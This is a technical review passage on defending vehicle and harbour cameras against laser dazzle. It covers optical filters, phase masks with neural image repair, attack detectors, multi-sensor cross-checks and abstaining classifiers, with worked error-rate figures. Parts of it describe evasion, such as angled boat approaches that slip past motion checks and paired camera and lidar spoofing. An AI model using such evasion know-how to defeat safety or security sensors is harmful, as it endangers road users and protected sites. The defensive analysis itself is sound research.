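Tesla's poor-visibility warning can come only after the cameras have recorded a degraded image. Other defences act earlier, on the light, or later, on the software's output. Engineers designed many of them to protect the sensor or restore the image. Few tests of these defences count false positives, so their effect on false positives often has to be inferred from how they work.

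### Filters, polarisers and shorter exposures

A filter in front of the sensor blocks some wavelengths and passes the rest. When it blocks the laser, it removes the streaks and ghosts along with the white patch, so the software has no false shapes to report. The clearest evidence is for infrared-blocking filters, with which Kühr's classifiers classified every attacked sign correctly. *SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), puts the cut-off of such filters at roughly 700 nm. An attacker using invisible light at 830 to 980 nm therefore needs far more power.

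Visible lasers are harder to filter out because the defender may not know the wavelength in advance. A filter wide enough to stop every green laser would also dim green traffic lights.

Even a well-matched filter lets a little of the laser light through. If it passes one part in 10,000, the white patch becomes about 22 times narrower by the cube-root law, but a laser at a million times the saturation level still reaches the sensor at 100 times that level. In an infrared test published in 2024, a continuous laser of about 300 mW at a wavelength of 4.57 µm dazzled a thermal imager through filters designed to pass only other wavelengths. The effect was strongest with the filter whose passband lay closest to the laser's wavelength, probably because a filter blocks less well near the edge of its passband.

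A polariser filters light by polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate. *Laser Shield* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) proposed one as a defence for self-driving cars. Many lasers emit light that vibrates in one direction, whereas most light from a scene vibrates in every direction. A polariser set at right angles to the laser's vibration blocks nearly all of the beam and about half of the light from the scene. If it is 10 degrees off, it passes 3% of the laser light. A beam of unknown or changing polarisation would get through more easily, as would light that has lost its polarisation by scattering off a rough surface.

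A shorter exposure raises the light level at which pixels saturate in proportion, so a tenfold cut shrinks the white area about 4.6 times. It does little against ghosts, because it dims the ghost and the scene behind it by the same factor. The tenfold cut also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 3.2 when noise comes mainly from the random arrival of photons, and a short exposure sharpens the stripes from flickering light. Shortening the exposure can therefore reduce misses near the laser spot without reducing false positives elsewhere.

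### Masks that spread the laser spot

A phase mask is a transparent plate of varying thickness placed at the lens opening. It delays parts of the light wave by different amounts, so the lens no longer focuses a distant laser to a small spot. Light from every other point in the scene spreads in the same way, which blurs the recorded picture, and a program has to undo the blur.

*Learning to See Through Dazzle* (Peng, Fleet and colleagues, 2024) uses a mask that spreads the laser over many hundreds of pixels and lowers its peak a thousandfold. A laser at a million times the saturation level, where damage may begin, then reaches the sensor at about a thousand times saturation. The sensor survives, but the centre of the spread light is still white. The mask prevents saturation entirely only when the laser is below about a thousand times the saturation level.

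The repair takes three steps:

1. A neural network receives the blurred picture with a blank border around it. It removes noise, fills in the saturated area and extends the picture into the border, because the blur has pushed some of the scene past the sensor's edge.
2. The program splits the result into 16 feature images, which emphasise different kinds of detail, and removes the known blur from each.
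3. A second network combines the 16 images into the finished picture, working at a coarse and a fine scale.

The second step uses a Wiener filter. In simplified form, the share of a detail that it recovers is:

recovered share = H² / (H² + n)

H is the share of the detail's contrast that survives the blur, and n is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. With n at 0.01, the filter recovers 96% of a detail that kept half its contrast, but only 20% of one that kept a twentieth. It cannot recover a detail that the blur has removed completely, so the choice of mask matters. According to *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems*, which tested a mask at long distance, an axicon pattern removes some levels of detail entirely. The blur from the cubic plate used in that test changes little with distance, so one correction can serve near and far objects.

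Peng's team trained the networks on 10,000 photographs with simulated lasers and got good results up to a million times the saturation level. The laboratory test, at about 10,000 times saturation, used a single scene photographed with and without the laser. On the structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect copy, the version that did best in simulation fell from 0.87 to 0.64 in the laboratory, below the simplest version, which scored 0.80 in both. The sharper methods left ghostly traces of the laser pattern in the repaired pictures, which could cause false positives. The team attributes these traces to reflections inside the lens that were missing from the training pictures.

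NeuSee, a 2025 system by Peng and colleagues, added simulated lens flare to the training pictures and replaced the fixed mask with a learned one for all visible wavelengths from 400 to 700 nm. Training had two stages because blocking the laser conflicts with letting light from the scene through. The mask and the repair network first trained together, and then the network continued training while the mask stayed unchanged.

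In simulation, with lasers up to a million times the saturation level, the average difference between repaired and true pixel values was 10.1% smaller than with the older mask. It is unclear how much better the new mask suppresses the laser, since the text gives a factor of five and a figure caption gives a factor of a hundred. The team reports no laboratory test of NeuSee, so nobody knows yet whether the simulated flare solves the 2024 problem.

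Some optical defences are meant only to prevent damage. *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a camera that is deliberately out of focus to widen the laser spot, and software that rebuilds a sharp picture. As with a mask, its false positives would depend on how the software rebuilds the picture.

### Can a repaired picture contain invented objects?

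Image repair can invent details, because a network that fills in a saturated area has to guess from the surroundings and from its training pictures. Peng's training also encouraged convincing guesses. A separate network learned to tell repaired pictures from real ones, and the repair network scored better when its output passed as real. Another part of the score rewarded closeness to the true picture, which limits invention where the camera recorded something but cannot help much where it recorded nothing. Peng and colleagues warn in their review of earlier methods that programs which favour sharp edges can produce errors when those edges belong to unwanted objects or artifacts.

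The network in *基于全局语义学习和显著目标感知的激光干扰图像修复*, a Chinese paper on repairing laser-damaged images, also learns to give the main object in the hidden area a clear outline and consistent texture. It was tested on images of aircraft, bridges and roads, and rated on how realistic the content was and how complete the objects were. This may help an operator when the laser hides half of an aircraft. But a network trained on images that usually contain a target could also turn a shadow or a patch of runway into one. A detector would then report the false target with high confidence, because it has the features the detector responds to.

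Such an error barely affects average picture quality. In a 256 by 256 pixel picture, the size Peng's networks work with, a false object of 12 by 12 pixels covers 0.2% of the area. Even if each of its pixels is wrong by half the brightness range, the average error grows by only about 0.1% of that range.

Neither of Peng's papers reports running a detector on the repaired pictures. The closest tests involve ordinary glare. *LightsOut* found that better flare removal improved detection. *Object Detection in YOLOv5 Framework with Light Glare Handling* describes a system for security cameras at an Indonesian university gate that cuts out headlight glare, fills the holes and then runs YOLOv5. Testing whether repair introduces false objects would require repairing dazzled pictures of empty scenes, running a detector on them and counting the objects it reports.

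Repair can also do harm when there is no laser. *From Fog to Failure* (2025), a study of haze-removal software, warns that needless processing can degrade clear images and introduce false positives. Most cameras rarely or never encounter a laser, so a repair network that runs on every frame would process nearly all frames unaffected by laser light. A camera with a mask needs repair on every frame because the mask blurs them all. With an ordinary lens, the software could repair only the frames that need it, provided it can recognise them.

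### Recognising the attack

Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, built such a recogniser for vehicles. They took the simulated beam and spot attacks developed by Duan's and Hu's teams and fixed the settings, so that an attacker need not search for a new pattern each time. The fixed streaks and neon-green circles still reduced recognition accuracy and disturbed the combination of camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Simple image filters and colour analysis caught the obvious patterns, but subtler ones required shape analysis. The combined system detected attacks with over 90% accuracy and ran in real time on a compact computer.

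Accuracy alone does not determine the false-alarm rate. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, 90% accuracy could mean the system catches 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches every attack but raises an alarm on 20% of clean pictures.

On the road, that difference would matter more than the accuracy. A million frames is about nine hours of video at 30 frames a second. If 100 of those frames are under attack, a recogniser that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean frames raises about 50,000 alarms, of which only 90 are real. If the car ignores the camera during every alarm, it loses 5% of its clean frames and misses more objects. If it brakes instead, a false alarm has the same effect as a false obstacle. Waiting for several flagged frames before reacting would not remove a false alarm caused by a low sun, which can stay in view for seconds.

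Speed also limits what such a system can do. *Laser Guard* (2025) filters out about 70% to 75% of laser-altered street signs and 80% of other altered objects. It takes about 24 ms to detect spots and 57 ms to detect beams. A camera at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 ms, so the beam check lasts almost two frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 m. That delay is tolerable, but the quarter or more of altered signs that get through still produce wrong labels. Detecting an attack also does not recover the correct label, as PatchCleanser's certified errors in Sato's tests showed.

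### Why agreement cuts false positives

A cross-check accepts a detection only if the next frames, another sensor, or other properties of the object support it. The committee that Nassi's team built against phantoms checks the object's other properties.

Requiring several matching frames before accepting a detection removes most random errors. If a detector makes a false report in 5% of frames, independently each time, any three consecutive frames will all be false about once in 8,000 times. A steady ghost would still pass this test, but software could discount any detection that moves as Man's ghosts did, along the line through the lamp and the centre of the image. That check requires the lamp to be visible, and it may be outside the frame.

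Suppose two sensors each falsely report an object in 1% of empty frames and miss 5% of real objects, and the system acts only when both report an object. If their errors are independent, the system acts on 0.01 × 0.01 of empty frames, or 1 in 10,000. Misses nearly double, because both sensors detect only 0.95 × 0.95 of real objects, or about 90%.

If the same glare, dirt or attacker can affect both sensors, their errors are correlated. With p for the rate of each sensor and r for the correlation, the rate at which both report is:

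both report = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The same formula applies to false reports and to correct detections, with p at 0.01 or 0.95:

| Sensors | False reports in 10,000 empty frames | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 100 | 5% |
| Two, independent (r = 0) | 1 | 9.75% |
| Two, partly failing together (r = 0.5) | 50 | 7.4% |
| Two, always failing together (r = 1) | 100 | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second sensor removes only half of the false reports instead of 99%, and misses still rise by almost half. With complete correlation, the second sensor changes nothing. If the car instead brakes when either sensor reports an object, and the sensors are independent, misses fall to 0.25% but false reports rise to 199 in 10,000.

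Two cameras of the same model behind one windscreen are a poor cross-check on each other because they share the same sun, dirt and software. A camera and a radar make a better pair. Visible light does not affect radar, so a false detection caused by light appears in the camera's output but not in the radar's.

When two sensors disagree, the system also has to determine which one to trust. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) compares depth measurements from cameras and lidar, and uses the mismatches to detect an optical attack and identify the compromised sensor. Identifying the compromised sensor generally requires a third source of evidence, because two conflicting distances show only that at least one is wrong.

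### Appearance against motion

Some checks compare an object's label with its behaviour. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, detects and corrects wrong labels in self-driving systems using objects' static and dynamic attributes and the relations between them. For example, a "pedestrian" moving at 60 km/h would be suspect.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies the idea to uncrewed boats that attack ports disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. A shore camera assigns each boat a class, radar measures its motion, and the system raises an alarm if a boat of that class would not normally move that way. PercepGuard, an earlier check for cars, took the motion from the camera's own images, so an attack on the camera could corrupt both the class and the motion. Using radar makes the two more independent.

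The check does not depend on what caused the camera's wrong label, so it could also catch one caused by light, although the study used no laser. Reifschneider tried printed patches on the hull, which hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts gave it a harmless label.

No recordings of real attacks were available, so the tests joined recorded approaches by harmless boats to simulated attack runs. The harmless traffic came from a week of position reports that vessels on the US coast transmitted in June 2023, which stood in for radar. One check limited speed, to 21.9 knots for pleasure craft. Another limited the closing rate to 10.9 knots, where closing rate is the speed at which the boat gets nearer to the protected site. When boats labelled as pleasure craft turned to attack within 4 nautical miles, heading straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check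 flagged 94% to 95% of them and the speed check only about 12%.

A boat can get past both checks by approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, it closes at only about 10 knots, and the two checks together flagged 27% of such runs. An angled run like this takes about 10 minutes, compared with 5 for a direct run at the same speed.

At least one of the two checks raised a false alarm on 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and on 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. A harbour with 100 pleasure craft approaching each day would have about 12 false alarms a day, and probably no attacks in most years. Neither check raised an alarm on any of the 95 fishing and sailing approaches, but that sample is small.

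These alarms also provide real data on how often checks fail together. Among 757 harmless approaches, the speed check raised 21 alarms and the closing-rate check about 32. If the two were independent, they would coincide about once. They coincided 16 times, a correlation of about 0.6. They overlap because both use the same track, and a fast pleasure boat heading for its berth exceeds both limits. Requiring both alarms would cut false alarms from 37 to 16, but the system would then catch at most about 12% of direct runs at 15 to 20 knots, because the speed check catches no more than that.

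### Attacks on combined sensors

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, most of them on a single type of sensor. Fifteen included real-world tests, and only 7 examined attacks on systems that combine sensors. Even so, 16 studies recommended combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

How a system combines its sensors affects what a light attack can do. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their detections, as in the two-sensor example above. In early fusion, a single network receives the data from all the sensors before any decision is made. It learns in training how much weight to give each sensor, so no rule requires the lidar to confirm a strong false signal from the camera.

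To show the risk, Khan's team simulated an attack on the camera and lidar at once. The team cut pedestrians out of street photographs, pasted them into other scenes, and added clusters of false lidar points at matching positions. In the scene shown, the program reported the nonexistent pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car with 0.43. The team attributes the car's lower score to its distance.

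The evidence is weaker than it looks because the program tested, PointPillars, may not have used the camera image. The review elsewhere lists it among programs that work from lidar points alone. If the tested version did so too, the pasted pedestrian made no difference, and the result shows only that false lidar points can fool a lidar detector. Repeating the test with only one of the two signals falsified would settle this. The simulation also assumed that the attacker could produce a clean picture of a pedestrian in the camera, but the team notes that a strong laser may instead saturate the sensor and lower the network's confidence. Matching two false signals in place and time is much harder than dazzling one camera, so combining sensors should still remove most accidental false positives from glare.

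### Training on dazzled pictures

Designers can also train the recognition software on dazzled pictures. Duan's retrained network resisted simulated beams better but still failed in 77.2% of attacks. Whether this training lowers false positives depends on the pictures. If every streak in the training set lies across a real object, the network may learn to associate streaks with objects and report objects that aren't there. Training on dazzled pictures of empty scenes teaches it that a ghost or streak can appear where there is no object.

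Training on heavily saturated images can also cause false positives. If a picture shows a white patch on a pole at a junction and is labelled "stop sign", the network can produce that label only by relying on the pole and the junction. On the road, it would then report a stop sign wherever glare hides the top of a pole.

### Answering "unknown"

A classifier that can answer "unknown" does not have to guess. When it should give that answer depends on how harmful a false label is compared with an "unknown". If a false label is ten times as harmful, the system should withhold the label whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

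Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 dazzled signs and gets 300 wrong. If a rule withholds 400 of the labels, including 250 of the wrong ones, 50 of the remaining 600 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 8%. The rule also withholds 150 correct labels, which become misses unless another sensor or a person supplies them.

It is hard to estimate the chance that a classification is wrong. A softmax score is a poor guide because it can be high for an image that resembles none of the classifier's categories. The share of saturated pixels inside the object's bounding box would be a more direct sign of a possible error, as would disagreement with another sensor. In a system with only one camera, neither would reveal a ghost image with no obvious saturation.

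An attacker can also exploit the "unknown" answer by making a camera return it for as long as the laser shines. A guard who gets "unknown" from an alarm camera can go and look, but a car at speed has to slow down or rely on its other sensors. In Reifschneider's system, the motion checks give no result when the track is too short or when the class assigned by the camera has no motion model, as with "generic civilian vessel". Unless someone examines those cases, a disguised boat with that label escapes the motion checks.
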